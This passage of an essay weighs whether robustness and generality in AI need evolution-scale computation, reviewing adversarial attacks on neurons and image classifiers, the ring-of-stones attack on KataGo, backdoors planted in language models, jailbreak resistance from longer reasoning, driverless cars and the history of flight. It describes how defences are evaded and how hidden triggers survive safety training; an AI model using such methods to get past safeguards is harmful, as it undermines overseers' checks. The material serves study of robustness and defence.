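Guo and colleagues attacked brain cells more directly, recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where cells respond to objects such as faces. They trained an artificial network to predict each site's response to a picture. They then used the network's gradient to design small alterations that should change the response as much as possible, showed the altered pictures to the monkey and retrained the network on the results. They repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of their smallest alterations grew 2.7 times.

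The monkey's cells were about a tenth as sensitive to adversarial alterations as the units of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than those of two networks that had gone through adversarial training. Guo and colleagues probably underestimated the cells' sensitivity, because they knew the artificial networks exactly but the monkey's brain only through an approximate model. The smallest alterations affected the cells even though people could barely detect them and scored 51 percent on a test where guessing gives 50. Somewhat larger alterations made cells respond more strongly to pictures that normally had little effect on them than to the kind of object that normally excited them most.

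This is good evidence that evolution didn't make individual cells extraordinarily robust. It is weaker evidence about what the monkey saw, because the rest of the brain may correct the errors of individual cells. A network can also have fragile units and still give the right answer. Guo and colleagues left open whether the brain makes such corrections or whether primate vision is less robust than people assume. To find out, someone would have to attack a person's judgments over many rounds, as Guo and colleagues attacked the monkey's cells. None of these studies did that.

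### The tricks that animals fall for

Cruder attacks occur in nature. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick even when it has grown several times larger than they are. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the answering flashes of females of other species, then eat the males that arrive. Some orchids look and smell enough like female wasps that male wasps try to mate with them and carry off the pollen.

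Brains also make mistakes when no opponent is trying to fool them. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like a female's wing cases but much larger. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that some birds would rather sit on a giant model egg than on their own. Such exaggerated signals, which animals prefer to the real thing, are called supernormal stimuli. Humans make similar mistakes. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails, even to someone who has just measured them.

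The beetle's ancestors never met beer bottles, so selection had no chance to correct the error. The warbler is a harder case, because cuckoos have exploited birds like it for a very long time. Many host birds have learned or evolved to throw out eggs that look wrong, and many cuckoos have evolved eggs that match the host's. But better defences can also make a bird abandon nests that contain only its own eggs. Suppose cuckoos visit one nest in twenty, and a stricter bird would save those nests but mistakenly abandon one in ten of the others. It would raise fewer chicks, so selection would leave the weakness in place.

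Natural opponents also search much less effectively than a computer. A cuckoo can't calculate a gradient through a warbler's brain. Without the gradient, an attacker would need about 150,528 trials, one for each colour value, to work out one small step, and the victim would have to stay the same throughout. By the sixth day, Guo and colleagues had about 100,000 samples from one monkey. A moth may get only one trial with a particular bird, because it dies if the attack fails.

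The search therefore takes place over generations and finds tricks that work on most members of a species, from different angles and in different light. A pattern that fools only one bird looking at one branch would be useless to a moth's descendants. So natural opponents put hardly any pressure on brains to resist the precisely fitted alterations that fool neural networks. Still, an opponent that doesn't fit its alterations to each case can make learning harder. In the first model that Schmidt and colleagues studied, one fixed alteration for each class fools any learner that has seen too few examples.

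### What did evolution's computation buy?

The pessimist's case is strongest for robustness to changed conditions. Animals have to recognise food and enemies in rain, at dusk and from behind, so selection has strongly favoured vision that copes with these changes. People have generally handled distorted pictures better than neural networks have. But Veerabadran and colleagues note that the gap has narrowed as networks and their training data have grown, and that machines now do better on some kinds of noise.

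Robustness to changed conditions isn't always easier than robustness to attack. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower limit on the data needed also applies if an opponent shifts the average of a whole class instead of altering individual examples. But natural changes such as dusk and rain aren't chosen to do the most harm, and an animal meets them often enough to learn about them.

Much of this learning must take place within a lifetime. If Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet is anywhere near right, robust recognition takes at least 10^10 parameters, more than ten times the number of bits in the brain's inherited design. A human brain has plenty of synapses to hold that many parameters, but their values have to be set by growth and experience. At three glances a second for sixteen hours a day, a child gets about 60 million unlabelled views a year, four times the number of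 pictures in ImageNet. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) supports this explanation, since it reports that machine vision became more robust when researchers changed what the networks saw during training.

Evolution could have contributed rules that make this learning easier. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a learner with the right prior information could need less data than their theorem requires. Their rounding step is one such rule, and it takes only a few bytes to write down. Random variation in neurons' responses may be another. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding similar variation to artificial networks made them harder to attack in both vision and hearing, though somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. Engineers can copy such rules even if evolution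 took a long time to find them.

Evolution probably produced some resistance to natural opponents, but that resistance is specific to each species and often incomplete. A warbler's ability to spot a strange egg wouldn't help it detect unrelated kinds of deception. Humans resist fraud more through suspicion, memory and other people's warnings, much of which is learned or cultural.

There is little reason to think that evolution selected for robustness to optimised attacks, because brains never met them. Any resistance brains have must be a by-product of something else. People clearly resist the attacks that fool ordinary networks, but researchers have had no direct access to a human brain's gradient, so they don't know how people would do against an attacker who had it. Evolution may never have produced robustness to that kind of attacker, so a pessimist who wants it in machines can't use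 evolution's computation to estimate how much computation it would take.

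## What does robustness cost in machines?

Machines, unlike brains, face attackers who can calculate a gradient, and researchers can measure how much computation each defence needs. They have done this most thoroughly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and ships. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by the share of pictures they label correctly under attack, usually by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An ordinary network on the list labels 94.78 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the altered ones.

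### How adversarial training works

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a typical version of adversarial training and count its arithmetic. For each batch of pictures:

1. The program adds a small random alteration to each picture.
2. It runs the network on the altered picture and calculates, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error.
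3. It moves every value 2 levels in the harmful direction, then pulls back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. It does steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. It adjusts the network's connections so that the network labels the original correctly and gives the same answer for the altered version.

We can measure the computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on one picture. An ordinary training step takes about three, one to get the answer and two to calculate how each connection should change. Each round of the attack takes about two, because it needs the gradient for the pixels but not for the connections. Ten rounds take 20, the unaltered picture takes another one, and the final adjustment takes six because it uses both versions of the picture. The total is 27, nine times as many as ordinary training.

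The best robust networks also train on far more pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make hundreds of millions of similar ones. Their best network trained on 500 million pictures, which took more than 10^21 FLOP. A smaller network of the same type, which classifies about 96 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, uses roughly 10^10 FLOP per forward pass. Training it in the ordinary way, with 200 passes through the 50,000 pictures, takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, so the robust network used more than 3,000 times as much computation.

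### How far is that from human level?

With that much computation, the network labelled 73.71 percent of the attacked pictures correctly. Adversarial training had reached 44 percent in 2018, so the method gained about 30 points in six years. The result still ranks first on RobustBench. One later entry scored 75.28 percent on AutoAttack but fell to 73.10 percent under a stronger attack. The list has no entries from after 2024, though that may only mean nobody has updated it.

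To find out how much more computation would help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and qualities. One of the formulas they fitted to the results was

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but no amount of computation reduces E. The formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. It also implies that the previous record holder was too large for the computation its developers had. A network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about one point using the same amount of computation.

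Even with unlimited perfect training pictures, the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90 percent. Humans performed about as well on a rather limited test, in which three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have recognised every picture the network got right, their average score on the whole set is 90.46 percent. On the same assumption, OpenAI's GPT-4 would score 85.31 percent. The pictures were altered to fool the network, so these scores don't measure how well people or GPT-4 would do against attacks aimed at them.

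Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because the alteration had hidden the labelled object or produced a different one. Leaving those out raises the network's score to 79.49 percent and the human score to 96.46 percent, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

They estimate that closing the gap with current methods would take about 10^30 FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That conversion is right if each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is realistic for the chips and number format they name. The 10^30 estimate is much less certain, because it extends a curve by nearly nine orders of magnitude and the human score is almost the same as the predicted maximum. Accuracy hardly rises with computation near a maximum, so moving the target by one point could change the estimate enormously.

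The prediction also depends on the choice of curve. For one set of synthetic pictures, a curve without the constant E predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOP. Two curves that include it put the lowest possible loss at 0.55 or 0.56, which would make 0.50 unreachable with any amount of computation. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that a few more orders of magnitude of computation would be enough.

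| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 | about 3 × 10^17 |
| Best robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues | over 10^21 |
| A human brain in its first thirty years (Erdil) | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Training GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 |
| Human-level robustness on CIFAR-10, extrapolated | about 10^30 |
| All nervous systems in evolutionary history (Cotra) | 10^41 |

A pessimist could find support in this table. If telling cats from ships in tiny pictures takes 10^30 FLOP, robust competence at everything people do might take vastly more. The extrapolated figure is eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's, so the compute needed for general competence could be far higher than 10^30 FLOP without exceeding Cotra's figure.

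But a human brain learns to recognise these objects, along with everything else it learns, using 100,000 to 10 million times less computation than the extrapolation requires. So 10^30 FLOP is an estimate for one training method applied to one kind of network, not the least computation that robust recognition needs. The lower-limit reading could still be right if children learn so efficiently because of inherited rules that only an enormous search could find. A study of one narrow task can show that a method is reaching its limits, but it can't show whether a better one is hard to discover, and it doesn't measure generality.

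### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with undefended ones. The 98 trained against the standard CIFAR-10 attack labelled 87.49 percent of unaltered pictures correctly on average, about 7.6 points less than undefended networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each value by only 4 levels, the average loss was 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, it was 17.5 points, but the undefended network was often of a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the loss was 14 points.

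The loss in accuracy varies between networks. Two robust networks slightly outscored their undefended counterparts, and recent robust networks do better on ordinary pictures than early ones did. But the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 are about 6 points behind the best undefended classifier, which reaches 99.5 percent. A developer who only cares about average performance has little reason to accept this loss, and that may be part of why robustness has improved so slowly.

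### A cheap defence inspired by eyes

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to copy some of the simple rules that may make human vision robust. Fort estimated that their method used 100 to 1,000 times less compute than other leading defences.

People recognise an object from a series of slightly different images, because their eyes make tiny involuntary movements, called microsaccades, that shift the image on the retina. They also see less detail and colour away from the centre of their gaze. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by giving a network four copies of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. An attacker then has to find an alteration that works in all the copies.

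They also noticed that an attack rarely disrupts the whole network. When an altered image of a dog makes the final layer output "car", the earlier layers mostly still respond as they would to a dog. So they combined the predictions of many layers. With an ordinary average, one badly wrong layer could decide the result, so they used a rule borrowed from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The rule first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

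Without any adversarial training, the defence scored about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With a little adversarial training, it scored about 78 and 51 percent, which would have been the best results on both. But it started from a network that someone else had trained on ImageNet, so part of the computation it needed had already been done.

AutoAttack applies the same attacks to every network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) built an adaptive attack, designed for this particular defence. Under it, the accuracy of their version of the network fell from 62 to 11 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 percent on CIFAR-100. The random changes and the voting rule had made the gradient so erratic that standard attacks missed misleading alterations that still existed, a problem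 researchers call gradient masking. As a check, Zhang and colleagues built a network in which every picture was guaranteed to have a misclassified neighbour. The attack that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had relied on found such a neighbour for only 60 percent of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues' first evaluation understated the defence's robustness, reporting almost none. Fort found that their attack applied the limit of 8 levels to each round's change instead of the total, so over 20 rounds the picture could change by up to 160 levels. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and thanked him. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort also gave a preliminary score of more than 20 percent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the network. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained version, which had a claimed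 score of 78 percent, because it wasn't public.

After correction, little of the claimed shortcut remains. Eleven percent is a quarter of what plain adversarial training achieved in 2018, though more than the zero of an undefended network. Copying the eye may therefore have added a little robustness with very little computation, unless a better attack would remove that too. Zhang and colleagues write that, apart from adversarial training, every defence with only experimental support has eventually failed. Two other approaches have mathematical guarantees, but one of them must combine roughly 1,000 noisy predictions for every picture, which moves much of the computation from training to use.

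### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers might be an unfair test of robustness, because they learn from labelled examples and face an opponent only if someone adds one. Programs that play the board game Go learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent in every game. KataGo became much stronger than any human this way.

Yet a research team trained another program to beat KataGo, and by 2023 it was winning more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the same tactic without a computer's help, and could then beat several superhuman programs.

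*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences. In the first, the defending program trained on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness. In the second, researchers repeatedly trained a new attacker against the defender, then trained the defender against that attacker. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring.

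These results are more worrying for the optimist than the ones for pictures, because Go has simple rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and KataGo plays extremely well on average. People see the threat to a ring of stones after far fewer games than KataGo needed. They seem to learn a general idea about surrounded groups, while the programs learn something that works for nearly every group in normal play.

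But the results don't show that robust play takes computation on evolution's scale. A system that plays against copies of itself may never learn to fix its blind spots, because its opponents share them and don't exploit them. More games of the same kind would not necessarily help. A bird, by contrast, deals with many species of predator, parasite and prey, each with different senses and habits. If that variety makes animals robust, engineers may need a wider variety of opponents more than they need additional computation.

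### Programs that evolve against each other

Experiments in artificial coevolution have tested whether competition can go further and produce general abilities. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI let simulated agents play hide-and-seek in a small world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls using ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later, the seekers found that they could ride on top of a box into the shelter, which the designers hadn't expected. The agents learned all of these skills by competing over hundreds of millions of rounds, without being rewarded for using tools.

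The researchers then tried the agents on five new tasks outside the game. On three of them, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and performed better in the end than agents that hadn't. Some of what they had learned therefore carried over, but only to tasks in the same simulated world. The agents also became very good at exploiting faults in that world's physics, a skill with no use anywhere else.

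In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) coevolved computer programs in Core War, a game from the 1980s. Two or more programs, called warriors, run on the same simulated computer, and a warrior wins by making the others crash so that it is the last one running. Because programs and data share the same memory, a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions and even its own. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place, as a species may have to keep evolving to keep up with its enemies.

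In each round, a language model writes and revises warriors, and the experiment keeps those that do best against all the winners of earlier rounds. If each warrior only had to beat the latest winner, the search could cycle without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. Over many rounds, the warriors became better at beating human-written programs that were not used in the search. Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved alike, although nothing forced them to.

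The warriors' generality across opponents is real, and it came from far less computation than anything in nature, but they got no better at anything except Core War. The search also started with a large advantage because the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written code. It could therefore propose changes that mostly made sense, whereas random changes usually break code. Using a language model this way skips much of evolution's blind variation, but the total computation must include the model's training.

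### Do larger models become more robust?

Developers have been making models larger for other reasons, so any robustness gained along the way requires no extra resources. Larger vision models do seem to handle damaged or unusual pictures better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that their failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50 percent for a small model to less than 15 percent for the largest. These rates are averages over random changes, objects and patterns placed over the picture, and common kinds of distortion. None of these is an attack designed for the particular model, so the trend is more about robustness to changed conditions than to a determined opponent.

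For language models, the evidence is mixed, as the earlier studies collected in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) show. In one study, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Another found no connection between size and resistance to attack among models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a third found that larger models were more vulnerable to one type of attack. Most of these studies compared two to five sizes from a single model family.

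Canale proposes measuring how much work it takes to bring a model of size N up to a fixed standard of safety:

work = a × N^α

The work grows more slowly than the model if α is less than 1, and faster if α is more than 1. Canale applied this to published data from adversarial training of Pythia, a family of open language models, on classification tasks. The computation needed to keep the attacker's success rate below 10 percent grew as N^0.60. A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much defensive training, or between 2.6 and 6 times given the uncertainty in α. As models grow, the defence takes up a smaller share of the computation in the whole training run.

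This result has two limitations. First, the standard assumes a fixed attack, but in the experiments behind the data, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did. Second, the formula may look better on small models than on large ones. Suppose the total work is the sum of two parts, one growing as N^0.6 and the other as N^1.2. The first part can account for most of the work while models are small, but the second eventually exceeds it as models grow. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

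Another of Canale's experiments fits the Go results. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in five models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour, but without it the backdoor survived in four of the five models. Fixing a known weakness took almost no computation, but the defender had to know the trigger first.

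Longer reasoning may help as well. OpenAI researchers reported in early 2025 that giving the company's reasoning models more computation for each answer made many attacks less likely to succeed, in some cases almost eliminating them, although there were important exceptions. This approach uses the extra computation on every answer instead of once during training. It works best when the model can recognise the problem by thinking about it, and helps less when the request leaves room for argument about what is allowed. Even so, attackers who adapt to a defence still defeat most of the defences that researchers test.

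### Rare events on the road

Most machines will face rare situations more often than skilled attackers, and driverless cars are the best-known case. Cars could drive well on average long before anyone trusted them to drive alone. In 2007, six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic, in a competition run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Several of the competitors joined a Google project that later became Waymo. Waymo first opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

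The delay makes sense when you look at how rarely people fail. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident's worth of deaths for every 80 million miles, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, a company needs

ln(20) × 80 million ≈ 240 million miles

without a single death, and more if there is one. A test of ordinary driving can't replace this, since a car could perform perfectly for a million miles and still be far more dangerous than a person.

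Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025. Its researchers reported that over the first 56.7 million of those miles, the cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This is strong evidence about injuries, even though the company did the study itself, but 100 million miles was too few to settle whether the cars also have fewer fatal crashes.

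These results count against the claim that robustness in the physical world needs anything close to the computation evolution used. The engineers relied on laser sensors, detailed maps, remote staff who can advise when a car can't interpret a situation, and service areas chosen to be manageable. These aids limit what the success shows, since a person who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in a town that nobody has mapped. Regulation and the price of the sensors also slowed progress, so rare events don't explain the whole delay.

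When robustness problems slowed progress, the cause was often a lack of experience rather than computation. A fleet of self-driving cars that covers two million miles a week meets a once-in-100-million-miles event about once a year. Simulation can produce thousands of variations on such an event, but only after someone has seen it or thought of it.

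## Does the history of flight show that evolution's cost can be skipped?

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce today's flying animals, while the Wright brothers went from reading about flight to flying an aeroplane in under five years. Optimists about AI have used this comparison since Moravec's 1976 paper. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo developed the comparison into a detailed argument and checked part of that argument against data on early engines.

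### Would an easy problem leave the brain simple?

Kokotajlo was replying to a common argument that powerful AI must be far off because brains have some important feature that evolution took a long time to produce and engineers don't know how to reproduce. He thinks brains would have many such features even if powerful AI were easy to build.

Suppose a simple neural network would be enough for general intelligence if it were ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Evolution still wouldn't have produced that network. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, and a baby with such a brain couldn't be born. A childhood ten times longer would give predators far more chances, so selection favours instincts that save learning time. Clever refinements also take little extra search, because selection is already testing millions of animals. And a highly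 capable brain with no built-in drives might never reproduce, so some of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right goals.

The brain's complexity is evidence that AI is hard only if evolution would be more likely to produce a complicated brain when AI is hard than when AI is easy. Kokotajlo thinks evolution would almost certainly produce one either way, so the brain's complexity is only weak evidence that AI is hard.

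This weakens the pessimist's claim about what evolution's computation achieved. Some of that computation may have gone into reducing energy use and learning time, which matters less to an engineer with plentiful power and data. But the argument doesn't show how much, and it gives no positive reason to think that AI is easy.

### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo uses the history of flight to argue that evolution's cost can be skipped. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who predicts that people will fly within a few years of building motors with more power for their weight than bird muscle. A sceptic answers that birds flap, soar without effort and steer through gusts, that nobody understands how, and that evolution needed billions of generations to get there. Today's optimist makes much the same prediction about neural networks as large as a human brain and trained for as long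 as a human lifetime, and today's sceptic raises much the same objections.

Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power and weight of engines from different years, and they plotted the engines' power-to-weight ratios on a graph with a bar marking the ratio for bird muscle. Engines reached the bar at about the time of the first aeroplanes. Kokotajlo had guessed this before he saw any data, which makes the match more convincing than if he had tried many variables and kept the one that fitted. The data are rough, though, because many of the steam engine weights include the whole locomotive and the bar comes from a single species of bird. He thinks the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful for their weight as that species' muscles.

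The Wrights' first engine provides a direct check. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), reports that Orville Wright calculated its power at Kitty Hawk as 12.05 horsepower. Hobbs gives its weight as 140 to 180 pounds, and notes that weights from the time sometimes included accessories and sometimes didn't. One horsepower is 746 watts, so the ratio is between

12.05 × 746 ÷ 82 kg ≈ 110 watts per kilogram

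and

12.05 × 746 ÷ 63.5 kg ≈ 140 watts per kilogram.

*1903 Engine*, a page on a website about the Wrights, lists the engine at 12 horsepower and 180 pounds, which agrees with the lower result. Birds' flight muscles deliver very roughly 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight and several times that in a steep take-off. The Wrights' engine therefore produced about as much power per kilogram as a bird's flight muscles do in steady flight.

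Earlier engines were much heavier for their power. Introducing the lecture published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the engineer Octave Chanute recalled that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier. At that ratio, a 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the Wrights' whole aeroplane with its pilot. Their design couldn't have left the ground in 1886, however good its wings were.

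### Did engines or insight set the date?

By 1901, Wilbur Wright no longer thought engines were the obstacle. Hobbs quotes a lecture in which he said that several builders had made motors weighing 9 pounds per horsepower, half the weight his plans allowed for. *The Wright Brothers* reproduces another passage, in which he said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines but not how to balance and steer. Once somebody solved that, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

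So the brothers started with gliders, which need no engine. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had steered his gliders by shifting his body, but the Wrights concluded that this was inferior and potentially fatal, according to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*. They wanted the pilot to balance the machine by changing the forces on its wings. Their gliding experiments of 1900 and 1901 suggested that the published figures for air pressure on curved surfaces were wrong. In October 1901, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they tested model wings on a bicycle wheel mounted at the front of a bicycle. They later used a wind tunnel.

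These tests show how engineers can avoid a search as long as evolution's. The Wrights could test a wing by itself and quickly try another shape. Natural selection acted on whole animals, which also had to find food, resist disease and breed, so a good wing on a sickly bird was usually lost.

Insight also reduced the power the Wrights needed. They designed their propeller blades as rotating wings, and *Wright Engines & Props* reports that 66 percent of the energy used to spin the propellers became thrust. From 12 horsepower, that gives about 8 horsepower of useful work. Propellers that were only 50 percent efficient would have needed 16 horsepower for the same result, which is the top of the range Hobbs gives for that engine.

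Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a much better engine than the Wrights and still failed. His assistant Charles Manly had rebuilt it to produce 52 horsepower, and according to Google Arts & Culture, no engine had more power for its weight until 1906. Langley's aircraft, the Aerodrome, weighed 750 pounds with its pilot, according to the Linda Hall Library, so it had about four times the Wrights' power at about the same weight. Its last attempt failed on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Langley had enlarged the small unpiloted models that flew well in 1896, but *Langley Aerodrome A* explains that their aerodynamics, structure and controls didn't suit a full-sized aircraft. In 1914, pilots got a modified Aerodrome into the air with an 80-horsepower engine, but they could hardly turn it.

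| Engine | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 8 |
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 27 |
| Motors that Wilbur Wright cited in 1901 | about 180 |
| Wright engine, 1903 | 110 to 140 |
| Manly's engine, 1903 | about 670 |

Kokotajlo thinks that who flew first depended on insight, but that the decade in which somebody would fly depended on engines. The table fits this fairly well. Engines were far too heavy in 1886 and light enough by 1901, and the Wrights flew two years later. But they had been working on control since 1899. If nobody had, flight might have come much later, and a single case can't show how much later.

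The power of bird muscle is not a fixed threshold for flight either. Human muscle at its best produces only about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel. Its designers had lighter materials and seventy-five more years of aerodynamics to draw on, so better knowledge can make up for a weak engine.

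Kokotajlo argues that the reverse is also true, since engines 100 times as powerful would have let very crude designs fly. His example, a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight low down, would have been unstable. A pendulum swings back because its pivot stays in place, but rotors tilt with the craft, so their thrust doesn't pull it upright. In a later comment on *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he admitted the mistake and wrote that it had made him take more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights. Extra power makes more designs workable, but people still have to find one. Modern quadcopters, for example, have crude shapes and strong motors, but they rely on sensors and a computer to correct their balance many times a second.

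### What does an objector have to show?

Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI, but he thinks it would be strong evidence if a wider study found that other attempts to match nature had followed the same pattern.

Until then, he asks anyone who points to some feature of the brain to show both that AI needs the feature and that developers won't get it soon after they have enough computing power. Somebody in 1895 might have said that no machine could fly without a bird's energy efficiency and control in the air. Aeroplanes didn't need the efficiency, and the Wrights worked out control within a few years.

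Kokotajlo considered the ability to learn from few examples the most promising feature for an objector. The objector could argue that an AI system can't learn to run a company by trial and error, because thousands of companies would go bankrupt, and the world might change before the system had enough experience. Larger networks do learn from less data, but on this argument they might still need more than people do, even after growing by a few orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up its factual claims for the example, and some seemed false to him.

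A pessimist can apply the same test to robustness and generality. General intelligence needs generality by definition. Robustness is essential in jobs where a rare mistake is disastrous, such as driving, but matters much less where somebody checks the work. Showing that developers won't achieve either soon is harder. Image classifiers remain easy to attack even after defenders have used thousands of times the usual computation, which is good evidence that one kind of robustness won't come soon. A similar case about generality would need a trend of systems staying narrow as they get larger.

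### How good are engineered versions of natural designs?

Christiano compared manufactured devices with the organs and organisms that do similar jobs. He found that the devices typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass for the same performance and took far more energy to make. Cotra drew on his research when she allowed for AI systems being less efficient than brains, and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives her factors as roughly 10 to 1,000.

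Some of the comparisons are very rough. Christiano estimated that a dialysis machine uses 170 watts, averaged over the week, and guessed half a watt for the kidneys because they make up about half a percent of the body's mass. But kidneys use around 8 percent of a resting body's energy, or 6 to 7 watts, so the machine uses only about 25 times as much. Solar panels convert a slightly larger share of sunlight than leaves do, but they take roughly 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as was used to make them.

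Even the largest of Cotra's factors is small compared with the amounts of computation in dispute. If an AI system needed a thousand times as much computation as Erdil's estimate for a brain's first thirty years, it would take 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, which is still at least thirteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. But Christiano's comparisons are between finished products, so they don't measure how hard the designs were to find. They also leave out organs that nobody can replace with a machine, such as the liver, many of whose functions researchers don't understand well enough to copy. These organs may have been the hardest to design.

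AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of flying animals and aeroplanes by multiplying each one's mass by the distance it travels on one joule of energy. The result was about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule for the wandering albatross, 0.61 for the Boeing 747, 0.21 for the monarch butterfly and 0.042 for the 1903 Wright Flyer. The first aeroplane flew even though it was about fifty times less efficient than an albatross.

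AI Impacts concluded that engineers had done better than evolution on this measure, because the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, scored 111.7. That score isn't comparable with the others, since it leaves out the solar energy that the Zephyr collects in flight. Without the Zephyr, the albatross has the highest score, though that score leaves out the energy the bird gains from the wind. AI Impacts considered the results weak evidence, because it had compared only a few flyers and none of them had evolved or been built purely for efficiency. It has said that a broader comparison of evolved and engineered solutions, close to the study Kokotajlo wanted, is still in progress.

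### Flight evolved four times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This suggests that flight was the easier problem. If so, the Wrights' success is weak evidence about how hard it is to build AI.

An observation selection effect explains part of the difference. Flight evolved four separate times, which is good evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. But people were bound to find at least one case of human-level intelligence, however hard it is to evolve. Some components of intelligence, such as tool use, did evolve in several lineages.

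How often something evolved is also an unreliable guide to how hard it is to engineer. No animal has evolved wheels to travel on, but people have been making carts for more than 5,000 years. Intelligence, too, could be hard to evolve but easy to build. The history of flight doesn't support that idea, though, because flight evolved repeatedly.

### Fusion and self-copying machines

Nuclear fusion seems to support the opposite conclusion. The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, and experiments have reached temperatures higher than those in its core, yet no commercial power station runs on fusion. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay imagined a fusion optimist who named temperature and pressure as the key variables and assumed that better magnets would control the hot gas.

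But the Sun is a poor model for a power station. It produces about 4 × 10^26 watts from 2 × 10^30 kilograms of matter, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram, which is thousands of times less than a human body. Even a perfectly controlled piece of the Sun would be useless for generating electricity, so engineers have to do far better than the Sun does. AI is more like flight in this respect, because a human brain already does what developers want a machine to do, on about 20 watts.

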